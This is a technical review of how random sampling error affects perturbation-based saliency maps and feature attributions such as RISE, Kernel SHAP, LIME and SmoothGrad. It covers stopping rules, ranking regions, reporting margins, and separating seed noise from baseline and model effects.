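On a 7 by 7 grid, 4,000 masks are a negligible share of all possible masks, but they are enough to cover some mask sizes completely. Only 98 masks keep a single cell or all but one, and Kernel SHAP uses 23% of its draws on them, about 920 of 4,000. Querying each of the 98 once would remove their sampling error and free more than 800 queries for other sizes. An ordinary bootstrap would still treat these masks as a source of noise.

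### Bayesian regression and rules for when to stop

In 2021, Dylan Slack and colleagues introduced Bayesian versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP. These fit the same additive formula but return a probability distribution for each coefficient instead of one number. They use a prior distribution centred on zero, treat whatever the formula cannot fit as random noise, and report a range that contains the coefficient with, say, 95% probability. The method also estimates how many more masks are needed to narrow the range to a chosen width.

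The size of this number is easy to work out for a simple case. Suppose all masks count equally, $p=0.5$, the prior is weak, and the misfit has a standard deviation of $s$. A margin of $\pm W$ then takes about

$$N\approx4s^2\left(\frac{1.96}{W}\right)^2$$

masks. With $s=0.2$ and $W=0.02$, that is about 1,500.

However, the "noise" in this regression consists mainly of joint effects, which are the same every time the model is run on a given mask. In the three-region example, querying all eight masks gives the exact coefficients, but a Bayesian regression would still report uncertainty about them. This matters less with 49 regions, because the sample covers so few of the possible masks that the joint effects in it behave much like random noise.

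S-LIME, which Zhengze Zhou, Giles Hooker and Fei Wang published in 2021, uses a statistical test to decide when to stop sampling. It builds LIME's formula by adding one feature at a time. At each step, it tests whether the leading candidate is ahead of the runner-up by more than chance would explain. If not, it estimates how many masks it would need for the lead to pass the test and draws more. Suppose that after 1,000 masks the leader is ahead by one standard deviation, and the test requires 1.645. The lead measured in standard deviations grows with $\sqrt{N}$, so S-LIME would need $1.645^2$ times as many masks, or about 2,700.

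Such a test would run forever if two regions had equal effects, so S-LIME needs an upper limit on the number of masks. If it reaches the limit, the result should be a tie. Testing again after every new batch also raises the overall error rate above the 5% of a single test, because each test is another chance to find a false lead.

### Filtering uncertain pixels

RELAX computes an uncertainty for every pixel, and a variant called U-RELAX removes pixels with high uncertainty. The uncertainty is the variance of the similarity over the masks, with each mask weighted by how visible it leaves the pixel. In the main tests, U-RELAX set a pixel's value to zero if its variance was at or above the median for that image. This removes about half the pixels from every map, regardless of how many masks were used.

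This variance corresponds to $\sigma_i^2$ in the RISE formula, the spread of the scores when region $i$ is visible. It is not the sampling error of the map, because it stays the same however many masks the method draws. Dividing it by the number of masks would give a figure that shrinks as the map improves.

The variance also tends to be lowest for the most important region. In the three-region example, the exact variance is 0.032 for A, 0.107 for B and 0.097 for C. Keeping A visible removes the largest source of variation, so the remaining scores are close together. U-RELAX would keep only A, and it would give B the highest uncertainty even though B contributes much more than C. For a purely additive score, the region with the largest effect always has the lowest variance, so the filter works like a threshold on importance.

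Wickstrøm and colleagues found that the filter improved a faithfulness score from 18.3 to 23.6 for one encoder and from 20.2 to 22.9 for a second, but lowered it from 21.3 to 18.3 for a third. They computed this score with a separate classifier, AlexNet, so it is weak evidence about what the encoders themselves rely on.

REPEAT starts from the objection that the spread of a pixel's value is often not what a reader needs to know. Suppose every pixel above 2 counts as important. A pixel with a value of 5.6 ± 1.2 is then as certain to be important as one with 5.6 ± 0.1. REPEAT therefore estimates how often a pixel passes the threshold:

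1. Make ten RELAX maps, each with new random masks.
2. In each map, call a pixel important if its value is at least the average of that map.
3. Combine the ten answers into an estimated probability $q$ that the pixel is important.
4. Report $q(1-q)$ as the uncertainty. It is highest, at 0.25, when $q$ is one half.

REPEAT also multiplies each pass by the pixel's value as a fraction of the highest value in that map. A pixel that passes in all ten runs at 70% of the highest value therefore gets $q=0.7$ and an uncertainty of 0.21, close to the maximum. If $q$ were simply the share of maps in which the pixel passed, its uncertainty would be zero. The plain share is the better choice for measuring sampling error.

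The share still describes a single map made with 1,000 masks. The average of the ten maps uses 10,000 masks, so its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. Users can run the same check on any RISE map without extra queries by splitting 10,000 masks into ten batches, making a map from each, and dividing the standard deviation across the ten maps by 3.2. With only ten batches, this estimate is uncertain by about 24%.

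Wickstrøm and colleagues report that REPEAT's uncertainty was almost always higher for satellite images than for ordinary photographs, so the uncertainty is useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs. This comparison does not test whether the uncertainty matches the sampling error, which would require comparing the uncertainty with how often pixels cross the threshold in further runs.

### Deciding which regions can be ranked

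Judging whether one region matters more than another requires the uncertainty of the difference between their values, not just the margin for each. In the worked case with 4,000 masks, the difference between two RISE values of about 0.4 has a standard deviation of about 0.010, because part of their error is shared. A gap below about 0.02 therefore can't be distinguished from sampling noise. Requiring that the two separate intervals not overlap would be too strict, because each extends 0.015 to either side and they separate only at a gap of 0.03.

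This threshold applies to two regions chosen in advance. A 7 by 7 grid has 1,176 pairs, and readers tend to look at the most striking ones. If the exact values of all 49 regions were equal, a 5% test would still find a difference in about 59 pairs. John Tukey's method for comparing all pairs at once keeps the chance of finding any false difference at 5%. With 49 regions, it requires a gap of about four standard deviations instead of two. This raises the threshold from 0.02 to 0.04, and bringing it back to 0.02 would take 16,000 masks. Subtracting the average score would have nearly the same effect, lowering the threshold to about 0.018 with the original 4,000 masks.

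Suppose the five highest values in a map are 0.46, 0.45, 0.44, 0.43 and 0.37. With a threshold of 0.04, the data don't support any order among the first four, but all four are clearly above the fifth. A report could list them as a group, and the heat map could give them the same colour.

Some narrower claims need less evidence. Kenneth Hung and William Fithian proved in 2019 that, under fairly mild conditions, an ordinary two-sided test between the first and second regions is enough to show that the top region really is the highest, without correcting for all 1,176 pairs. Roughly speaking, a region that is clearly ahead of the runner-up is even further ahead of the rest. Jeremy Goldwasser and Giles Hooker applied related ideas to SHAP and LIME in 2024. They test whether the top few places in a ranking are stable, and their sampling methods continue until those places are correct with a chosen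 probability.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure the same property by repeating the whole explanation. They run a method 50 times on one input and estimate the distribution of each feature's value over the runs. For two features with distributions $f$ and $g$, the distance is

$$D(f,g)=1-\frac{\int\min(f,g)}{\int\max(f,g)}$$

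which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A ranking is "$k$-stable" if $k$ is the largest number of top features for which every pair has a distance above a threshold, usually 0.9.

For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, a distance of 0.9 means a gap of 2.67 standard deviations between their means. If the errors are independent, the order of the two values would reverse in about 3% of runs. For RISE values with a standard deviation of 0.0077, the required gap is 0.021. The measure is therefore about as strict as a test of one pair, and it does not correct for the number of pairs compared.

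The tests used 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets. For random forests, SHAP's stable ranking was at least as long as LIME's on 74% to 100% of the inputs, depending on the dataset. LIME's was at least as long as SHAP's on 0% to 36%. In two of the datasets, SHAP gave almost the same values in every run.

It was sometimes easier to establish which features formed the top group than to establish their order. On data about customers leaving a company, LIME's top six features were clearly separate from the rest on about 60% of the inputs, while its top four were separate on only about 30%. It would therefore be better to choose the size of the group by where the values separate than to always highlight a fixed number of features. Fifty runs take a lot of computation for a neural network. Conti and colleagues found that fewer runs often gave similar results, but five runs exaggerated the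 distances on one dataset.

### What authors disclose

Recent guidance recommends reporting more detail than studies usually give with a heat map, but only some of the guidance concerns sampling. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist, based on the principle that a study should publish its map together with the assumptions behind it. They list the choice of random masks as a source of instability in RISE, LIME and Kernel SHAP. They want studies to measure each method's approximation error against a reference made with a larger budget before claiming that two methods disagree.

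Innani and colleagues call for standard measures of stability and for standard reporting templates in pathology, like those for medical prediction models. For gradient methods, they want authors to report details such as the baseline and the integration steps. Their main recommendations for masking methods are about realistic fills and tests of faithfulness, not the number of masks, their size or the seed.

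These details determine how much a reader can infer from a RISE map:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of masks | The sampling error shrinks with its square root |
| Grid size and keep probability | They affect the contrast, the noise and the number of comparisons |
| Baseline and blending | They are part of the definition of the target quantity |
| Mean and spread of the scores | With the number of masks, they give an approximate margin |
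| Seed | It allows exact repetition but gives no information about the error |
| A second map with a new seed | It shows directly how much the map changes |

Authors often report the number of masks without an error target. Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number by trial, and Gu and colleagues used a single fixed seed for TRACE. Authors who repeat their runs often report only averages over many images. For RELAX, Wickstrøm and colleagues reported pointing-game scores such as 72.6% ± 0.1 from three runs on 1,000 photographs, and concluded that the method was robust to the randomness of the masks.

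Such an average can be stable even if many individual maps are not. Suppose that in 100 of the 1,000 photographs, chance alone decides whether the highest point falls on the object, with even odds. The overall hit rate would still vary by only about 0.5 percentage points between runs. The main tables in REPEAT omit the variation between runs because it was too small to show at the printed precision. Someone who has to interpret a single map can learn much more by comparing two maps of the same input, as Koprolin and colleagues did for their weather forecasts.

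### When the margin is narrow but the target is wrong

The main objection to publishing these margins is that they cover only sampling error. In Sarpong and Commey's example of a product of two features, the first feature gets half the credit under one baseline and none under another, and with enough masks both values would have a margin close to zero. A reader who sees "0.500 ± 0.001" may conclude that the explanation is accurate to three decimal places, when another baseline would have given zero. The smallest margin may even come from the study that used the most queries to estimate a badly chosen target. Conti and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their measure, which gives a perfect score to a method that returns the same arbitrary values in every run.

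Other errors are hard to detect without a margin for sampling error. Suppose a region's value is 0.40 with a black fill and 0.45 with a grey one. If each value has a standard deviation of 0.0077 and the masks are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.011. A gap of 0.05 is far too large to be sampling error, so the fill must be responsible. With 200 masks instead of 4,000, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the same gap could easily be chance. The same reasoning applies when comparing two models, or one model before and after further training.

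Precise labels would also help. "Sampling error ± 0.015, black fill, keep probability 0.5" is harder to misread than "uncertainty ± 0.015", especially since U-RELAX and REPEAT use the word "uncertainty" for two other quantities. It is unknown whether readers would take such a label into account. In RELAX's user study, 13 people looked at ten photographs and chose, for each one, the map that best matched their own explanation. The unfiltered RELAX map received 79 of the 130 votes and the U-RELAX map 29. The study did not test whether a stated margin changed what people concluded from a map.

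## How much of the disagreement between maps comes from sampling

Many critics of masking methods think that the baseline, mask size and choice of model cause far more disagreement between maps than sampling error does. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, varied the baseline and the masks and got maps that highlighted different people in the same photograph. They concluded that such methods are unreliable and that nobody should use the current ones in practice.

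The choice of model can matter just as much. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) describes defendants whom two models both rated as likely to reoffend. The main reason was prior convictions for XGBoost, a model made of decision trees, but age for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. Both sets of Shapley values can be correct for their own model, so more masks would not make them agree. If most disagreement is of this kind, a more efficient estimator would make each explanation more precise but leave most of the disagreement in place.

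### Changing only the seed

Researchers can separate sampling error from other causes of disagreement by making several maps with the same settings but different random seeds, then changing one setting, such as the baseline, and making several more. The variation among maps with the same settings is sampling error. Any difference between the two groups that remains as the number of masks grows comes from the changed setting.

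For one region, let $\delta$ be the difference between its exact values under settings $a$ and $b$. If the masks are independent and the estimates unbiased, the expected squared difference between two estimates is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R_a-\hat R_b)^2\big]=\delta^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_a)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_b)$$

The two variances shrink in proportion to $1/N$, but $\delta$ does not change. The share of the disagreement that comes from sampling therefore falls from nearly all of it with few masks to almost none with enough masks, so the share has no meaning unless the number of masks is given.

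Correlations allow a similar check for whole maps. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how random error lowers the correlation between two measurements. Let $r_{ab}$ be the correlation between maps with different settings, and $r_{aa}$ and $r_{bb}$ the correlations between repeated maps with the same settings. The correlation between the two exact maps is then about

$$\rho_{ab}=\frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{r_{aa}\,r_{bb}}}$$

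Suppose a map made with a black fill and one made with a grey fill correlate at 0.60. If reruns with the same fill correlate at 0.70, the exact maps correlate at 0.86, and most of the apparent disagreement was noise. If reruns correlate at 0.98, the exact maps correlate at only 0.61, and the fill accounts for nearly all of the disagreement.

### Three runs on a thousand photographs

In the largest of these tests for RISE, Brunke and colleagues ran the method three times on each of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, using ResNet50 and 32,768 masks per run, about four times the usual number. They counted a photograph as converged if its three maps were all within an L2 distance of 2,000 of each other (the square root of the sum of squared differences over all pixels). Only 389 of the 1,000 photographs met this criterion.

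The meaning of this number depends on the threshold. A map of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels, so a distance of 2,000 corresponds to a typical difference of $2{,}000/\sqrt{50{,}176}$, or about 9 units per pixel. Brunke and colleagues do not state the scale of their maps. Two maps on a scale from 0 to 1 can't be more than 224 apart, so the scale must have been larger, unless they left out the square root when calculating the distance. On a scale from 0 to 255, which image files commonly use, 9 units is 3.5% of the range, and few people would notice such a difference. If Brunke and colleagues left out the square root and the maps were on a 0 to 1 scale, the typical difference would be 0.2 per pixel, and the test would be very lenient.

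The threshold was chosen because it was the most common distance in a histogram of 1,000 random photographs, apparently the same ones it was applied to, and a check by eye confirmed that it gave good results. With four times as many masks, every distance should halve, and the peak of the histogram would move to a distance of about 1,000. A threshold chosen in the same way would again pass about 389 photographs. The pass rate therefore depends on the shape of the histogram rather than the size of the sampling error.

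The test does show that some photographs have much larger errors than others. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the three maps were nearly identical after 32,768 masks, although some pairs were still above the threshold after 8,000. For a photograph of several goldfish, the maps never came close to the threshold. When Brunke and colleagues lowered the keep probability from 0.5 to 0.1, the goldfish maps converged, but only near the end of the run.

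They suggest that with half the image visible, at least one goldfish almost always remains, so every masked image gets a high score. This explanation points to sampling error. Suppose there are six goldfish, each in its own cell, and the score is 1 if any of them is visible and 0 otherwise. With 32,768 hard-edged masks, the comparison between a goldfish cell and a background cell is as follows:

| Method | Difference in RISE value | Standard deviation | Ratio |
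|---|---|---|---|
| Original RISE, $p=0.5$ | 0.016 | 0.0078 | 2 |
| Centred scores, $p=0.5$ | 0.016 | 0.0010 | 16 |
| Original RISE, $p=0.1$ | 0.53 | 0.019 | 27 |

At $p=0.5$ the score is nearly constant, so chance differences in how often the masks keep each cell dominate the map. Subtracting the average score removes most of this noise. Lowering the keep probability also reduces it, but changes the quantity the map estimates. If the real photograph behaves like this example, its map fails to converge because of the original RISE formula, not because of masking in general.

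The same problem seems to affect a minority of photographs. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 7.4% of RISE maps were nearly the same whatever the photograph showed, with a correlation above 0.8 with the plain average of all the masks. This mostly happened when masking hardly changed the model's score, for example because the object filled the picture.

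Qiu and colleagues attribute these maps to an inherent bias in how RISE generates masks, which covers some parts of the image more often than others. However, RISE's published procedure gives every pixel the same expected mask value, so any unevenness in the average mask is due to chance. A new set of masks would produce a different pattern, and centring would remove it. The same pattern could appear for many photographs only if they shared a set of masks.

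### Comparing a map with itself

Repeated maps also agree more closely when they share masks. In the weather forecasts of Koprolin and colleagues, the self-correlation reached 1.00 with 1,024 masks, but maps from two separate draws had a correlation of only 0.68. Each mask came from a grid of 18 by 36 cells, so even the longest run had fewer than two masks per cell.

If the self-correlation compares the map after $n$ masks with the same run's final map after $N$ masks, as seems likely, the first $n$ masks and their errors are part of both maps. With $c$ again the number of masks at which noise and real variation are equally large, the expected self-correlation is

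$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c/N}{1+c/n}}$$

The table uses the earlier estimate of $c=480$ and, for separate draws, the earlier formula:

| Masks so far | Correlation with the final map of the same run | Correlation with a separate draw |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 128 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 512 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The first and last rows match the reported figures, and the middle two are calculated. A high self-correlation after 512 masks therefore doesn't show that a new seed would give the same map. The same caution applies to the convergence curves for Sobol and RISE maps.

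Averaging over a dataset also hides sampling error. Petsiuk and colleagues ran their ImageNet evaluation three times and reported a deletion score of 0.1076 ± 0.0005 and an insertion score of 0.7267 ± 0.0006 for ResNet50. In the pointing game on Pascal VOC, the hit rate was 88.94% ± 0.61. They took the low deviations in the pointing game as evidence that RISE is robust to the randomness of the masks.

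If the scores of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set varied independently between runs, their average would vary about $\sqrt{50{,}000} \approx 224$ times less than a single score. A deviation of 0.0005 in the average would then mean a deviation of 0.11 for one photograph, as large as the average deletion score. So the small deviation in the average is compatible with very unstable maps of individual photographs.

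It doesn't prove that they were unstable, because the scores probably did not vary independently. For VGG16, the reported deviation of the deletion score was 0.0025, and the same calculation gives 0.56 for one photograph. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but even a value near 0.5 would be implausible, because that is the largest standard deviation a score between 0 and 1 can have. Perhaps all photographs in a run shared one set of masks, or the evaluation used far fewer photographs. In either case, we can't tell from the published deviations how much a single map changed.

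### Models disagree more than seeds in tabular data

The sceptics' strongest evidence comes from tabular data. Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets with 4 to 856 features, and compared their Shapley values only for cases where all five models predicted the same class. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' values was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

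A separate check compared these differences with sampling error. The variance was 0.145 across models, about 21 times the 0.007 between repeated runs of Kernel SHAP on the same model. The variance between runs was zero for TreeSHAP, which computes exact values. Sampling error therefore seems to explain little of the difference between models, but Thackshanaramana doesn't define what the variance measures, so it is unclear how visible either kind of variation would be in an explanation.

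Thackshanaramana's main experiment was also unusually easy for Kernel SHAP. It used the method only for logistic regression, with 1,000 samples per explanation. Logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each feature before converting the sum to a probability, so Kernel SHAP has little or no sampling error on it. Six of the 24 datasets also have at most nine features, few enough for 1,000 samples to cover every mask.

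To show that randomness in training plays no part in the disagreement, Thackshanaramana trained XGBoost on the same data with different seeds. The explanations had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000. This is one of the study's strongest results, but the correlation was probably perfect because the models were identical. The main experiment used XGBoost's default settings, with which it makes no random choices that would depend on the seed.

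Neural networks gave a different result. Two networks of the same type agreed at only 0.55, barely more than the 0.51 between a network and a tree model. The two networks differed in the seed used for training, not the seed used to draw the masks. But TreeSHAP doesn't work on neural networks, so sampling error in the explanations may also have lowered the agreement.

If one model relies on age and another on prior convictions, their maps should differ, so disagreement between models is not an error in explaining either of them. The variance of 0.145 matters to someone who wants to learn what causes reoffending or who is choosing between models. A defendant who asks why a particular model rated him high-risk needs the values for that model, and the only error in Thackshanaramana's comparison that affects him is the 0.007.

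### Using seed noise as a yardstick

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, compared how much an explanation changes when an input feature is rounded with how much it changes when only the random seed is different. He trained a random forest (which averages many decision trees) to predict from 12 census features whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Without changing the model, he then rounded each person's age to the middle of one of 3, 5 or 10 bins, which were either equally wide or held equal numbers of people. For 120 people, he measured how much the rounding and a new seed each changed the value that Kernel SHAP and LIME gave to age.

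Kernel SHAP's value for age changed by more than its seed noise in all six conditions, and the typical ratio of change to noise ranged from 2.4 to 59. LIME's value did so in only two, both with three bins. Without the reruns, a reader might have thought all six LIME results showed effects large enough to notice.

The ratio of 59 is large because the seed noise was only 0.0004. With three equally wide bins, the value for age typically moved by 0.02 on a probability scale. The explanation was still recognizable after rounding. The typical rank correlation between the features before and after never fell below 0.979, and the top three features usually stayed the same. Four times as many masks would roughly double the ratio without increasing the effect of rounding.

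A ratio below 1 doesn't show that rounding had no effect either. The maps before and after rounding shared a seed, so part of the random error cancelled out, whereas seed noise was measured between maps with different seeds. With ten equally wide bins, LIME's change was 6% of its seed noise. For that change to be twice the noise between maps with different seeds, LIME would need about a thousand times as many queries. Using the same masks for both maps is therefore a more sensitive test of whether a setting has any effect. Comparing maps with different seeds shows whether someone with one map of each kind could notice the effect.

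Rounding also changes the model's input. Patel proved that, for Kernel SHAP, his procedure is equivalent to explaining the unchanged model for a person with a rounded age, using background data that is also rounded. The values that persist across seeds therefore measure something slightly different from the original values, as they do when the baseline changes.

### Why images are often noisier than tables

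Agreement between reruns varies enormously between these studies:

| Study and method | Regions or features | Masks or samples | Per region | Correlation between reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, Kernel SHAP | 12 | 1,500 | 125 | 0.997 (ranks) |
| Patel, LIME | 12 | 5,000 | 417 | 0.944 (ranks) |
| Koprolin and colleagues, RISE | 648 | 1,024 | 1.6 | 0.68 (values) |
| Koprolin and colleagues, RISE | 648 | 32 | 0.05 | 0.06 (values) |

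Twelve features allow only 4,096 masks, so 1,500 different masks would cover more than a third of them, and using all 4,096 would remove the sampling error entirely. A 7 by 7 grid has too many possible masks to try them all.

Individual image regions also tend to have smaller effects than columns in a table. A single column, such as a person's occupation, can account for a large part of the prediction. An object in a photograph usually covers many cells that share its effect, and small effects take many more masks to detect.

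The estimator also matters, as the goldfish example showed for the original RISE formula. In Patel's test, LIME was less stable than Kernel SHAP despite using more than three times as many samples. However, Kernel SHAP used more model runs in total because it averaged each mask over 40 rows of background data, while each LIME sample took one run.

A table with hundreds of features can have the same problems as an image. One of Thackshanaramana's datasets has 856 features, which leaves 1.2 Kernel SHAP samples per feature. Agreement between tree models and logistic regression fell to 0.29 on datasets with more than 50 features, which Thackshanaramana attributes to joint effects that logistic regression cannot represent. Sampling error in Kernel SHAP could also explain some of the decline, and rerunning Kernel SHAP on those datasets would show how much.

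The evidence therefore supports the sceptics for small tables, where the seed makes little difference at ordinary budgets, but not for RISE maps with few masks per region or for photographs whose score hardly changes under masking. In those last two cases, if a reader compares two baselines or two models using one map of each, the difference may be mostly noise.

### Differences between baselines that persist

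Brunke and colleagues came close to the right test for baselines. They made RISE maps with 16,384 masks and five fills: black, grey, white, a blurred copy, and the colour that becomes zero after the network's usual preprocessing. They excluded photographs whose repeated maps differed by more than their threshold, so sampling error is unlikely to explain large differences between fills in the remaining photographs. In one photograph, the number of highlighted people depended on the fill. In another, the map highlighted a bird's left wing with one fill and its feet with another.

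These examples show that the baseline can change a map substantially, but not how often it does. Brunke and colleagues show only four photographs and don't report the average distance between maps made with different baselines. Comparing that with the average distance between maps made with different seeds would have shown directly whether the baseline or sampling causes more disagreement. The exclusion also removed the photographs with the largest sampling errors, so the remaining ones can't show which causes more disagreement for photographs in general.

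No fill is obviously neutral enough to end the disagreement. Earlier studies blurred images with a standard deviation of 3 or 5 pixels, but Brunke and colleagues found that a fully blurred image can still get a high probability for the class at those settings. They used 10 pixels, which brought the probability close to zero. A low probability is not enough to settle which fill to use, because the blurred image and the preprocessing colour both had one in their tests but gave different results.

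The fill can even reverse a comparison between two finished maps. Brunke and colleagues compared RISE with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from a late layer of the network, by covering pixels in a photograph of a flamingo in order of importance, as in the deletion test. RISE did better when they replaced the pixels with blurred ones, and Grad-CAM did better when they used the preprocessing colour. Both maps stayed the same, so a new seed for RISE's masks could not have caused the reversal.

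The size and density of the masks also affect the map, and these effects persist as more masks are used. For the goldfish photograph, they tried five keep probabilities and four grid sizes. None of the maps with a keep probability of 0.5 or more converged, and those that did converge looked different from one another. More masks would make each map more precise, but would not show which settings to prefer.

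### Unnatural inputs

Masking also gives the model images unlike any it saw in training. Qiu and colleagues cite research in which a classifier of handwritten digits was 91% confident about an image of random noise. If a network is similarly overconfident about a half-grey photograph, the RISE map includes that score along with the others. Averaging over more masks does not fix this, because the masked photographs are still unlike the training images. The problem also occurs in tabular data, where Patel notes that combining features from different people can produce a 17-year-old with a doctorate.

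RISE+, a method proposed by Qiu and colleagues, gives less weight to masks that leave a strange-looking image. It multiplies each mask's score by an "inlier score" from a second network, which estimates how much the masked image resembles the training data. The inlier score is 1 for the complete photograph and 0 for an entirely grey image.

This again changes the quantity being estimated. If the classifier gives every masked image the same score, all the contrast in an exact RISE+ map comes from the second network. Qiu and colleagues report that RISE+ gives reasonable maps in the 7.4% of cases where RISE produced little more than the average mask. But a map that highlights a sensible object may show which parts make the photograph look normal, rather than which parts the classifier relied on. Centring the scores first would guard against this, as it would for Score-CAM.

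### The speckle of gradient maps

Gradient maps often look noisier than RISE maps, with bright and dark pixels scattered across the image. Computing the gradient again for the same model and image gives the same map, apart from tiny rounding differences, so this speckle is not sampling error. A common explanation is that a network's score has many tiny fluctuations as the input changes, which hardly affect the score but make its gradient change sharply between nearby inputs.

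SmoothGrad, which Daniel Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses random sampling to suppress this speckle. It adds random noise to every pixel, computes the gradient, repeats this for perhaps 50 noisy copies and averages the results:

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

As $n$ grows, this average approaches the gradient of a smoothed version of the model, whose score for an image is the original model's average score over noisy copies of that image. The noise level $\sigma$ sets the amount of smoothing, so it is part of the definition of the quantity being estimated, as the baseline is in a masking method.

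For a single pixel, suppose the score is $x+0.01\sin(500x)$. The sine term changes the score by at most 0.01, but it makes the slope vary between −4 and 6. Smoothing with $\sigma=0.1$ removes the sine term almost completely and leaves a slope of 1. An average over 50 noisy copies estimates this slope with a standard deviation of 0.5, so two runs with different seeds could easily give 0.6 and 1.4. With 5,000 copies, the standard deviation falls to 0.05. SmoothGrad replaces speckle that is the same in every run with sampling error that more copies can reduce.

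## Whether a steadier map is a more faithful one

A method that returned the same map for every photograph would have no sampling error, but the map would contain no information about the model. Fel and colleagues included a similar baseline in their pointing game, one that always points to the centre of the picture. It hit the object 69.6% of the time on Pascal VOC, where, with ResNet50, RISE reached 86.4% and their Sobol method 89.6%. On COCO, whose scenes are more crowded, the centre baseline scored 27.8%, RISE 54.7% and Sobol 57.3%.

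### Variance and bias

Suppose that a perfectly faithful map would give region $i$ the value $f_i$. The expected squared error of an estimate then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R_i-f_i)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_i)+\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat R_i]-f_i\big)^2$$

More masks reduce only the variance. The bias depends on the baseline, the regions and the target quantity, and rerunning the method does not reveal it.

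A map with no variance can have a smaller total error than a noisy, unbiased one. In the three-region example, the scores of the full and empty images are enough to assign each region 0.267, an equal share of the total. This flat map has a squared error of 0.127 against the exact Shapley values, all from bias, while the plain weighted average of four scores had an error of 0.176, all from variance. The flat map is closer to the exact values even though it doesn't distinguish region A from region C. With six or more queries, the noisy map is closer on average.

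A mixture of the two has a lower expected error than either alone. Moving every noisy value 58% of the way towards 0.267 lowers the error to 0.074, but the heat map looks the same after rescaling, as with debiased RISE.

Blurring a saliency map reduces its noise but also flattens real differences between cells. In a row of cells whose errors are independent with standard deviation $s$, replacing each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours cuts the variance to a third. If one cell's true value is $h$ above its neighbours', the averaging also lowers its expected value by $2h/3$. For that cell, blurring reduces the mean squared error only if $h$ is below about $1.2s$. Using four times as many masks halves $s$, and so halves this limit. People may still find the blurred map easier to read when $h$ is above the limit, but it shows that cell less accurately than the unblurred map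 does.

### More masks with the same method

If only the number of masks increases, the bias doesn't change and the map should improve, which is consistent with the benchmark scores. Fel and colleagues measured the deletion score (lower is better) of their Sobol maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50V2, a revised ResNet50. The score fell from 0.151 with 492 queries to 0.132 with 1,476 and 0.121 with 2,460, then stayed at 0.121 with 3,936. Removing pixels in random order scored 0.235, so the first 492 queries produced about three quarters of the total improvement over random order.

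Sakowicz found the same pattern for RISE and VRISE, his version with irregular cells. These are his averages for the 142 single-object photographs:

| Masks | Deletion, RISE | Deletion, VRISE | Insertion, RISE | Insertion, VRISE | Pointing, RISE | Pointing, VRISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.616 | 0.619 | 76% | 73% |
| 250 | 0.111 | 0.099 | 0.639 | 0.646 | 83% | 81% |
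| 500 | 0.105 | 0.093 | 0.651 | 0.659 | 84% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.098 | 0.092 | 0.661 | 0.668 | 85% | 84% |
| 4,000 | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.670 | 0.678 | 87% | 86% |

All three measures improve from row to row for both methods, so using a few thousand masks instead of a few hundred would probably produce better maps. The gains shrink because the deletion score depends mostly on the first pixels removed. Once the class probability is close to zero, the order of the remaining pixels hardly affects the score, even if it still changes from run to run.

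### Steadier settings with worse scores

The same table is evidence against using steadiness to choose between methods. At every number of masks, VRISE was less consistent between runs than RISE but had better deletion and insertion scores. RISE did better in the pointing game here, but on photographs with several objects VRISE did better with 500 or more masks.

Grid size gives a clearer example. Sakowicz obtained these results for RISE on all 200 photographs, with 4,000 masks and a keep probability of 0.5:

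| Cells | SSIM between runs | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.9996 | 0.126 | 0.628 |
| 25 | 0.9995 | 0.110 | 0.643 |
| 49 | 0.9993 | 0.099 | 0.658 |
| 81 | 0.9990 | 0.093 | 0.661 |

The steadiest maps had the worst scores. Increasing the grid from 16 to 81 cells improved the deletion score by 0.033, about as much as increasing the number of masks from 100 to 4,000 did for single-object photographs. With a coarse grid, most of the error at 4,000 masks is evidently bias.

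The comparison between RISE, Sobol and HSIC points the same way. HSIC maps settled fastest in the convergence tests and RISE maps slowest. Novello and colleagues then scored all three on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with these results for ResNet50:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, 1,536 queries | 0.105 ± 0.003 | 0.481 ± 0.011 | 0.187 ± 0.035 |
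| RISE | 0.114 ± 0.004 | 0.554 ± 0.010 | 0.182 ± 0.034 |
| Sobol | 0.121 ± 0.003 | 0.370 ± 0.009 | 0.230 ± 0.034 |

The third measure, μFidelity, hides random sets of pixels, a fifth of the image at a time, and correlates the drop in the score with the sum of the map's values for the hidden pixels. A different method scores best on each measure, but the margins of error for μFidelity are too wide to separate the three methods, partly because μFidelity is itself an estimate from random masks. HSIC's lead over RISE on deletion is also small, but HSIC led on all four networks tested. RISE led on insertion on all four.

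### Why RISE does better on insertion

Novello and colleagues attribute the split result to differences between the two tests. Deletion starts from the full photograph, so a map does well if it picks out the few regions whose removal lowers the model's score most. Insertion starts from a black image, and they argue that a more spread-out map adds useful secondary information sooner. RISE maps are more spread out than HSIC maps.

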